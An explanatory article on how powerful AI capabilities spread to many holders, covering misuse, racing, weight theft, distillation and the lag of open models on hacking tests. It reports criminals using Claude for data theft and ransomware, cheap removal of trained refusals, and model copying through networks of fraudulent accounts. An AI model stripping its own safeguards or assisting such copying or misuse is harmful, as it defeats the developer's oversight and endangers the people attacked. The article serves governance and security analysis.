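# Access to powerful AI by many actors: misuse, early use and racing

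## The question and the argument behind it

Access to powerful AI by many actors is a topic in AI safety and governance. It concerns what happens when many companies, governments, groups and individuals can use very capable AI models. Some may use the models to do serious harm, and those who get a model early may hurry to use it before others have one. Researchers and officials disagree about how large either problem is and whether limiting access to a few actors would help.

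A case from 2026 connects the two problems. On 7 April the American AI company Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and used it to find thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme giving only selected defenders access to the model, warned that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted more specifically that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and could release them without protections against misuse.

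So for some months one company, Anthropic, has a list of ways into much of the world's software, and it expects others to be able to write a similar list before long. Anthropic reported flaws so that somebody could fix them. Another party in its position could use or sell them, and would have reason to do so soon, because a flaw is worth little to an attacker once everyone has installed the fix. Does the prospect of many parties having such a model create a safety problem, and does it push the first holders into a race?

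AI capabilities kept improving through the rest of the year. In November OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, limited its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers after the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser in tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers, testing unreleased models separately, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but that none posed an immediate threat to the public.

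### Models, weights and safeguards

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time. A model loses that label when better ones come along, but it keeps the same capabilities.

A model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run and alter the model. Developers use safeguards to stop harmful use. They train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor accounts and check who the customer is. The same weights can run with more or fewer of these safeguards. In November 2026, Anthropic sold one underlying model under two names, as TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes. Claude Fable 5.2 was for general customers, while Claude Mythos 5.2 had fewer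 safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and was mainly for organisations that had passed a verification programme.

Most people use a frontier model as a service. They send requests over the internet to computers that the company controls, and the weights stay there. The company can watch for misuse, close an account or tighten the safeguards. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run them on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts, describes a range of options between full secrecy and full openness, including services that let customers retrain a model without receiving its weights. It stresses that releasing weights is irreversible, because nobody can recall every copy, and that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards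 by training it further.

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, gave a homelier version in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A model is like a helper, he said. Some companies control every dealing you have with the helper, and others let you take it home and do what you want with it. Plenty of people have done so: Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, listed more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", the slang for a model whose refusals someone has stripped out. (The count is a sign of how common the practice is. It presumably takes in many weak models that could do little damage.)

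A *holder* is any party that can use a model's capabilities, whether through its weights, a paid service or restricted access. *Proliferation* is the spread of a capability to more holders.

### Who the holders might be

Developers have a model's weights before anyone else does. They compete with one another for revenue, reputation and a better next model.

Criminals mostly want money. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes cases of misuse that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025. In one, a criminal let Claude choose which data to steal and how much ransom to demand. In another, a criminal with little technical skill used Claude to build ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and sold it as a service.

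Terrorist groups may want to cause mass death, or the fear that it spreads. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring over 5,000. The paper argues that a similar group with AI assistance could do far worse. The cult is good evidence that such intentions exist, but because it attacked without AI, it provides no evidence about uplift. Uplift is how much better someone does at a task with a model than with the other tools available to them.

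Hostile states want intelligence, money and the means to damage an opponent's infrastructure. The Decoder reported that North Korean operatives used Claude to fraudulently get remote jobs at American technology firms. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has said that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later, according to WPXI's *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses*. A state that does this would highly value a model that could break the encryption. Which states count as hostile depends on who is judging, and a Chinese official may well include the United States.

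Allied states run much of the same software as the leading country and want to protect it, probably without depending on that country's goodwill. Anthropic's June expansion included organisations from more than 15 countries. Later that month the US government ordered the company to keep foreign nationals, including those from allied states, away from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by switching them off for every customer, as reported in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

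An AI developer's home government wants to know what the models can do, to protect its own networks, and to gain military and intelligence advantages. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It also said that developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards. A week earlier, the Pentagon had announced agreements with seven AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. A government may therefore have a less restricted version than ordinary customers do.

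A malicious actor is any person, group or state that would use a model to cause serious unlawful harm. The term could apply to any kind of actor on the list, including a developer's employee or a friendly government.

### The argument in five premises

1. A capability that one developer has today reaches many other holders soon.
2. Some of those holders would do great harm with it, and better defence would not fully offset the harm.
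3. A holder that expects this gains by using its model first, for military purposes and to speed up AI research.
4. Holders in a hurry take less care over safety.
5. One's own government is no safe exception, since it too may misuse a model or rush.

Capabilities can spread by release, sale, theft, copying or independent development. Copying includes distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs to give it some of the same abilities. The key measure is the capability lag, the time between the first model reaching a capability and a stated group of others having it. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. The cryptography findings are a small piece of evidence for spread by independent development, since two companies reached them separately. But both companies are among the leading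 laboratories, so the case is a poor guide to how fast a criminal gang would acquire the same capabilities.

In June 2026, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders who wanted the order against Anthropic's models lifted told the US government that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, the Associated Press reported. If they were right, much of this capability had already spread, and one more actor with Mythos adds less danger than it seems to. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible.

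Whether harm outruns defence depends on how much a technology helps attackers compared with defenders (the offence–defence balance), which varies by field. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in biology, where cures take far longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread. They say the same of power grids and water systems, whose operators may leave known flaws unfixed for years. They concede that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, withstands attacks better. Anthropic hopes defenders will gain a permanent advantage in software generally.

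The gain from early use also takes different forms. A military advantage that rests on software flaws fades once the other side patches them or gets a comparable model, while an advantage in AI research might grow. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times, and note that even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year. They expect the pursuit of such a breakthrough to tempt rivals "to act before their window closes", and cite Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, so the examples are better evidence that states are tempted to strike early than that they tend to do it. Early use can also be benign, as in Anthropic's programme, which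 tries to use a lead quickly to make repairs. The argument needs the stronger claim that holders would gain by attacking first, or by pushing ahead with AI research faster than they can check it.

The claim that hurry reduces safety is easy to believe but harder to show. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI system if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. This is a conjecture about what officials would do. The cryptography case is more concrete. The NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend this line of research, according to a New York Times report relayed in AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026),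 and the companies appeared to confirm that they were carrying on. "Slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries," they wrote. If the argument were right, one would expect companies to reason this way, that stopping achieves nothing because others will get there anyway. But the companies had also reported the weaknesses to the government, kept their methods secret and tightened security, so the case is evidence of pressure against slowing down but not of carelessness.

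The claim about one's own government rules out the simple solution of letting only a trusted state have the strongest models. An American official told the Associated Press that tests with US intelligence agencies had used Mythos to identify flaws in highly sensitive government systems within hours, but added that this did not mean the model could exploit them that fast. The agencies were testing their own side's systems, and could presumably use the same model to look for flaws in other people's. A government also has police and surveillance powers that no criminal gang has.

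### What each conclusion needs

The claims about spread and harm are enough to conclude that wide access is a safety problem. If capabilities reach many actors, and some of them do damage that defenders cannot repair, the problem exists even if nobody rushes.

A race is a contest in which each party gains from being first and therefore accepts risks it would otherwise refuse. The conclusion that one will occur depends on the claims about early use and haste, and on the holders believing, rightly or wrongly, that capabilities spread. Terrorists need not be involved, since two cautious states that would never help them could still rush for fear of each other's lead. Models might also leak to criminals even if no state saw an advantage in acting first.

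A shorter lag makes misuse worse, because defenders have less time to prepare. The pressure to hurry, however, is probably greatest when the lag is neither very long nor very short, because a leader 20 years ahead can take its time and a leader one week ahead gains hardly anything from early use.

Neither conclusion strictly depends on the claim about one's own government, but that claim affects which remedy to choose and who should count as a danger.

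### Three dangers that people run together

Misuse is when someone with access to a model deliberately uses it to do harm. Accidents caused by haste happen when a developer or an army skips tests and then loses control of a system or deploys one that fails. Power becomes concentrated when one company or government gets so far ahead that nobody else can restrain it, which might happen without anyone breaking the law. If everyone with access meant well, there would be no misuse, but the other two dangers would remain.

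Published lists of AI risks divide them somewhat differently. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, named "autonomy risks", "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power" among his concerns, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), the essay quoted there, divides misuse by the size of the actor, with small actors using biological and cyber weapons and large ones using AI for totalitarian rule. His autonomy risks, in which AI systems develop unpredictable or misaligned goals, overlap only partly with accidents caused by haste, because a system could go wrong even if its developer was in no hurry. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Their chapter on systemic risks covers labour markets and human autonomy, so a government that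 uses AI to entrench itself has no obvious place in the scheme.

It is important to distinguish between the dangers because reducing one may increase another. Nonproliferation policy, which tries to keep a capability from certain actors, makes criminal misuse harder but gives more power to those who still have the capability. Publishing a model's weights has roughly the opposite effect. Adaptation means preparing for a capability to spread by reducing the harm it can do. This avoids part of the trade-off because patching a hospital's network makes it safer from both extortionists and any government's hackers. However, adaptation does not slow down a laboratory that is cutting its tests short.

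## What it means to possess a model

A student who pays for a chatbot and a spy agency that has copied the chatbot's weights are both holders, because both can use the model's capabilities. The company that runs the chatbot can cut the student off at any time, but it can't stop the agency from using its copy and may not even know the copy exists. It therefore matters whether a holder has access through the company or its own copy of the weights.

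### Degrees of access

*How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, sorts access into seven levels. At level 0, nobody outside the developer can use the model. At level 1, the developer publishes a paper about it, which may help a rival build something similar. Level 2 is the ordinary online service. Level 3 adds some view of the model's workings, mostly for researchers, but the model stays on the developer's computers. People can download the model at levels 4 and 5, though only level 4 requires an application or registration. At level 6, everything is public, including parts that a developer can still hold back at level 5.

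Brammer's working group rated the risk of malicious use as low at levels 0 and 1, medium at level 3 and high at level 6. These are expert judgements, and the smooth rise probably obscures the most important step, between levels 3 and 4, when a copy leaves those computers and the developer loses most of its control. The application form at level 4 is a weak barrier. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers case by case, and the weights leaked online within about a week.

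The seven levels describe what a developer chooses to share. They leave out people who steal or copy a model, as well as the developer's own staff, so the table below rearranges and extends the levels.

| Way of holding a model | Can the developer revoke access? | Can the developer watch its use? | Can the holder remove safeguards? | Hardware the holder needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | Yes | Yes | No, though some users trick their way round them | An ordinary computer |
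| Vetted access | Yes | Usually | No, but the developer may have relaxed some already | An ordinary computer |
| Insider access | Yes, unless the insider has made a copy | Yes, if it tries | Depends on the job | The developer's own |
| Distilled copy | No | Only while the copier collects answers | Yes, if the copy has any | Enough to train a model, then to run it |
| Stolen weights | No | No | Yes | Enough to run the model |
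| Published weights | No | No | Yes | Enough to run the model |
| A model of one's own | No outside developer exists | No | The owner decides whether to add any | Enough to train a frontier model, then to run it |

Some of these answers are less certain than they look in a table. A government agency with vetted access may run the model on a classified network, as the Pentagon's agreements with seven AI companies allow, and the developer presumably sees very little of that use. Dismissing an engineer ends their access to the model, but they still remember what they learned.

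Only some of a model's safeguards are part of its weights. Filters, account checks and monitoring are separate software, so anyone who runs the weights elsewhere avoids them with no extra effort. Trained refusals are in the weights, but removing them can be cheap. Brammer cites researchers who removed them from Llama 2-Chat 13B, a small Meta model, for less than $200. Retraining a much larger model would cost more, but the cost would have to be far higher to stop a state or a rich criminal group.

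A workable definition is that a party possesses a model if it can keep using it against the developer's wishes. Customers, vetted partners and staff don't possess the models they use, because the developer can end their access. Developers possess the models they trained, thieves possess the models they stole, and people who download published weights or own distilled copies possess those weights or copies.

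### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Weights are useless without computers to run them on. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a good test of how much this matters, because it is among the largest and most capable open-weight models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's official description, gives it 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, and stores most of them in a 4-bit format. Four bits are half a byte, so the weights should fill

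2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

All of this has to fit in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do a model's arithmetic. Nvidia's H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes, so holding 1,400 gigabytes takes at least ten of them, not counting the memory needed to run the model.

Ten H200s are too few to hold Kimi K3. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the released files at 1.56 terabytes, and Hyperstack, a company that rents out accelerators, measured the same size in its guide *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). The 4-bit format also stores a scaling number for each block of weights, and other parts of the model add to the total. Eleven H200s hold slightly less than the 1,561 gigabytes required, so the model needs twelve.

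Twelve accelerators don't work in practice either, at least with the usual way of splitting the model. The software cuts each layer into equal slices, one per accelerator, and as Hyperstack explains, the number of slices has to divide both 96 and 7,168, two dimensions of the model's design. Only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 divide both, so the realistic minimum is 16 H200s, or two standard servers of eight. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), the instructions for a widely used program for running models, also uses two servers. A single server of eight is enough with Nvidia's newer B300 accelerators, but the model barely fits, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026).

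(Kimi K3 consists largely of 896 sub-networks called experts, and only 16 of them work on any given piece of text. This saves a lot of computation but no memory, because every expert must be ready in case the model needs it next.)

Any state could buy two such servers, as could a university, a medium-sized company or a successful ransomware gang, but most individuals could not. Renting lowers the initial cost. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 older H100 accelerators for $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day and $46,000 for a 30-day month. The model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. The price is for spare capacity that the host can take back at any time, and Hyperstack has a commercial interest in making the job look easy. Still, even if the true cost were three times as high, a small group could afford a few days.

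The group gets limited capacity for its money. Hyperstack's server was set to handle at most 49 requests at once. Northflank, another hosting company, relays Moonshot's advice to use 64 or more accelerators, which presumably suits a business with many customers. A state with tens of thousands of accelerators could run hundreds of such clusters at once. Two parties with the same file can therefore differ enormously in what they can do with it, which a count of holders would not show.

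Renting machines also restores a little of the control lost by publishing the weights. The host has the customer's account and billing details and can switch off the machines. But it can't delete the customer's other copies of the weights, and the customer can try a different host. Many users don't need to rent machines, because companies, including Moonshot, offer Kimi K3 as a paid service. These users only borrow the model, and the service's operator can monitor them, but they can move to private hardware if they don't want to be monitored.

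Training a model costs far more than running one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study led by Sella Nevo, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Someone who obtains the weights avoids this expense. According to the study, a thief would then need only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the design the weights fit into), and might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

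### Copying by distillation

Someone who only has access to a model can also come to possess one without stealing the weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how a rival might do this without permission.

1. The copier gets access in bulk. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China, so a Chinese laboratory would go through resellers that spread requests over large networks of false accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the copying in with ordinary customers' requests.
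2. The copier picks a skill, such as programming, and sends a huge number of prompts that exercise it. Some prompts ask Claude to write out its reasoning step by step.
3. The copier saves each prompt with its answer as a worked example.
4. The copier trains its own weaker model on the examples, adjusting the weights until the model tends to produce similar answers.

The copier can also have Claude grade attempts at a task by the copier's own model and then train that model to get higher grades, or have Claude write thousands of practice tasks.

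Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this, in over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach, and this helps explain why the practice is hard to catch.

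The evidence comes from Anthropic's own records, such as internet addresses and details attached to the requests, and outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also competes with the three laboratories, and its post uses the episode to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which the company already supported. The technique itself is not suspect, since developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Fortune (2026) discussed the accusations alongside "industry standard practice". Anthropic's specific complaint is that the laboratories broke its terms of service and regional restrictions.

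If the counts are right, the laboratories collected a great many answers, but the counts don't measure how much the laboratories' models improved as a result. Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on American models, but its post includes no test that separates what they borrowed from what they worked out themselves. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges look more like help with particular skills than an attempt to copy a whole model.

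A distilled model learns, to some degree, the skills that the copier's prompts covered. It doesn't get the original's weights, and it may be poor at whatever the copier didn't ask about. Filters and account checks aren't copied, because they were never in the answers. A model trained on Claude's answers might learn to decline some requests as Claude does, but a copier who doesn't want this can leave the refusals out of the training examples. Anthropic thinks copies are unlikely to keep its safeguards, which sounds right, although the post cites no measurements. Copiers may also add their own restrictions. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

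Not everyone can distil a model. The copier needs a decent model to start from, engineers, and enough hardware for training, and Anthropic says that copying on this scale takes advanced chips. A criminal gang would do better to wait for a laboratory to distil a model and publish the result. Moonshot published Kimi K3 five months after Anthropic's accusation, but the accusation concerned earlier activity, so it is unclear whether anything in Kimi K3 derives from Claude.

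### RAND's security levels

Theft gives a party the original model with all its capabilities. How likely theft is depends on the developer's security, which is usually measured on a five-level scale from the same RAND study (2024). Each level is a set of protections meant to stop a particular class of attacker. Level 1 stops only amateurs. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) describes Level 3 as protecting against organised cybercrime and insiders. Level 5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions, whose expertise *SL5 Standard for AI Security* puts years ahead of what is publicly known.

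To build the scale, the researchers listed 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, from tricking an employee to a military takeover, and estimated how often each class of attacker would succeed. For example, they gave an amateur less than a 20 percent chance of succeeding by finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs the model, and the most capable states more than an 80 percent chance. These figures are rough averages of expert opinion. The researchers interviewed 32 people, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

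Moving up a level is a lot of work. The 2026 version of level 3 has 262 controls, which RAND thinks a company could put in place within 6 to 12 months. For level 5, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, 2026) proposes special buildings with devices that let data flow in only one direction, fixed software and little connection to the outside world. RAND says proven technology is enough to build them now. But they would protect finished models in uses such as national security, and it is hard to see how a company could train new models or serve millions of customers under such restrictions.

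In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or just below it. The rating came from two unnamed people, and Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not verify it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) cites a similar assessment made on the record by Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security. She said they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". The same article says Anthropic admitted in an August risk report that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. In ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), Anthropic replied that more investment was needed and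 that government and industry had to work together. OpenAI said it used multiple layers of protection.

A capable state could probably steal the weights of a leading model if it made this a priority. None of these reports describes a state doing so, but a quiet theft might never come to light. Any list of who possesses a frontier model may therefore be incomplete. The size of the weights offers some protection, because terabytes are difficult to move out of a building or a network unnoticed. But a company in a hurry has a reason to put off stricter security, because it would slow the company's research.

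### Three hard cases

In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, people without authorisation used the model through a contractor. By the definition above, they were borrowers. Use through a contractor doesn't by itself give anyone the weights, and Anthropic could presumably end it by closing that route. But revoking access doesn't take back the answers someone has already received. A person who obtains a working attack on common software in one afternoon with a model like Mythos has most of what an attacker would want from possessing it, at least until someone fixes the flaw. A published list of approved partners also looks less informative after this case, because approving an organisation means trusting its staff, its contractors and the security of all their passwords.

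Somebody allegedly placed a recording device at OpenAI in October 2026. If the allegation is true and the device worked, it could have captured conversations, but not 1.5 terabytes of weights. Conversations can leak know-how, such as which training method worked and which failed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that such insights are spread across documents, code and people's heads, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. Whoever listened would not possess OpenAI's model, but they might be able to build their own sooner if they already had the chips and the engineers. A laboratory could protect its weights well and still leak its best ideas, and RAND has a separate five-level scale for protecting insights.

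In tests by SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses AI risks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused none of the offensive tasks. This suggests that someone who holds the weights can use the model for tasks of that type without first removing its refusals, a step that people usually assume is necessary and that takes a little money and skill.

A model that doesn't refuse tasks may still do them badly. In Moonshot's comparison, GLM-5.2 scored 46 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73. Their scores were closer on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at the command line, at 83 and 89. Models with safeguards don't block everything. Moonshot's in-house programming test has 80 tasks, some of them related to cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 refused one and fell back to another model on 13, while GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity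 safeguards stopped it on 10. Most of those tasks were probably harmless, so the numbers aren't comparable with SaferAI's, but they do show that safeguards on hosted models block some requests.

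## How quickly capabilities reach other actors

How far a follower trails the leader matters when comparing AI laboratories, but people worried about misuse need to know when a particular dangerous ability will be widely available. These questions can have very different answers, because a follower that never catches up can still spread everything the leader could do a year earlier.

### What the lag measures

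Take a level of capability c, such as writing a working attack on an up-to-date browser, and a group G, such as everyone who can download a model. The capability lag is

lag(c, G) = T_G(c) − T_first(c),

where T_first(c) is the date on which any model first reached c, and T_G(c) is the date on which members of G could first use a model that had reached it. The answer changes with the capability and with the group, so "the lag" means little until someone specifies both.

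Suppose open-weight models always stay six months behind the best closed model. Everyone then gets the closed model's April 2026 abilities in October 2026, and its October 2026 abilities in April 2027. In April 2027 the gap is still six months, but everyone has had the April 2026 abilities for half a year. If those abilities are enough to break into hospital networks, anyone could use them to do so, even though the best closed model is still ahead.

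A widening gap between the leader and its followers delays the spread of a capability but doesn't prevent it. If the gap grew from four months to eight over two years, followers would still cover 20 months of the leader's progress in that time. A capability stays exclusive permanently only if followers stop improving, or if everyone who reaches it prevents others from doing so.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time between its release and the earliest date on which a closed model had scored at least as high. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 had 51 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of difficult tests, which put it 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, had 60. The 3.4-month lag applies only to the 51-point level, and nobody could yet know how long open models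 would take to reach 60.

### Why the biggest spenders meet a danger first

Capabilities would spread even if nobody published or stole any weights, because training gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model. A developer invests i dollars, which buy an amount of computation f_h(i) at current hardware prices. The developer's algorithms, f_a, turn the computation into performance p:

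p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Hardware and algorithms improve each year, which has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. The *performance effect* is that the same investment yields higher performance, so the leading actor can also advance.

Some numbers make this clearer. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips double their performance per dollar about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Over two years, the two trends together would cut the cost by a factor of

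2 × 2^(24/9) ≈ 12.7.

A training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $8 million in two years and about $600,000 in four. A company that kept spending $100 million would, after two years, get what would have cost it $1.27 billion at the start. (Language models may follow different rates. But the calculation fits the paper's own example, in which the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.)

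If a dangerous ability requires a high-performing model, the largest investors will probably discover it first, because only they can afford such models. Smaller developers follow as the price falls. A government that monitors a few large developers should therefore see most dangers before they spread. Pilz and colleagues stress that the success of any countermeasure depends on how much time passes before smaller developers gain the same ability.

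In the model, everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms. In practice, leaders keep some improvements secret and have raised their spending faster than others, which lengthens the lag. The lag shortens when performance reaches a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer gives a noticeable lead. Some dangerous abilities may also have a ceiling. Once an AI model can reliably get into a poorly defended network, a better one adds little against that target.

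Publishing weights cuts this process short, because nobody who downloads a model has to wait for training to get cheaper.

A smaller developer could also reach a particular ability first by concentrating on it. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had the best score of any model on CyberGym, a test of work with software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But the score came from Z.ai's own tests, and outside tests of hacking rank the model lower, so this is only weak evidence that overall spending is an imperfect guide to who will be first at a specific skill.

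### The gap on general tests

The research institute Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months between January and May 2026. Both estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The 2026 gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

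For each day of the period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked back for the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. It then averaged the number of days between the two dates. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark results. It set a generous threshold, accepting a match if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the gap grew from four months to six.

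The method also starts the clock late for anyone interested in a fixed capability. If a closed model comes out in August and nothing clearly beats it until November, an open model that equals it the following April counts as five months behind, although eight months have passed since the capability first appeared. Epoch's table contains a case much like this. GPT-5 scored 150.0 and came out on 7 August 2025. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and came out on 20 April 2026, more than eight months later. (Each score has a margin of error of several points, so an earlier open model may really have been as good.)

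Public benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are. Epoch notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. That would increase Epoch's estimate of the gap from four months to seven or eight. The same analysis mentions that private tests may understate the capabilities of Chinese models, because testers often use outside hosting companies that may run the models badly.

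Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test developers had presumably not trained for, which involved reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. GPT-4 was one of the models that took longest to match. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, another WeirdML analysis, found that an open model, Llama-3-405B, took more than a year to match it.

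It is hard to tell whether the general gap is shrinking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, citing outside data, that the gap narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. Epoch's average gap rose by a month, a small change for such a rough measure.

### The gap in hacking

General scores may be a poor guide to a specific danger, so AISI measured hacking ability directly. In July 2026 it estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test.

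The first test used 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, with difficulty ranging from technically minded novice to expert. Each model got five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Only eight tasks were at expert level, so the test is less informative about the most dangerous skills. However, AISI found the same pairs of models matched when it used 96 tasks and 20 times as much text per task.

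The second test, called The Last Ones, was a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was behind the frontier even when it was new. Open models therefore looked closer to the frontier on single tasks than on long attacks, though AISI considers the evidence on long attacks weaker because it tested fewer simulated networks than single tasks.

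Two other estimates fall in the same range. Epoch estimated that GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, was 6 to 7 months behind on a cybersecurity version of its index. A study summarised in *Import AI 452*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, estimated a lag of 5.7 months for the older GLM-5, using tasks that ten professional hackers had helped to time.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. It judged that the model was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI can both be right, because GLM-5.2 was close to the best models of February, but Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made a large jump in April. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat that jump.

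Kimi K3, released the following month, did not repeat it. AISI and CAISI jointly tested the model on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get towards a working attack using 41 flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but couldn't manage the hardest levels. In October the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, as reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models.

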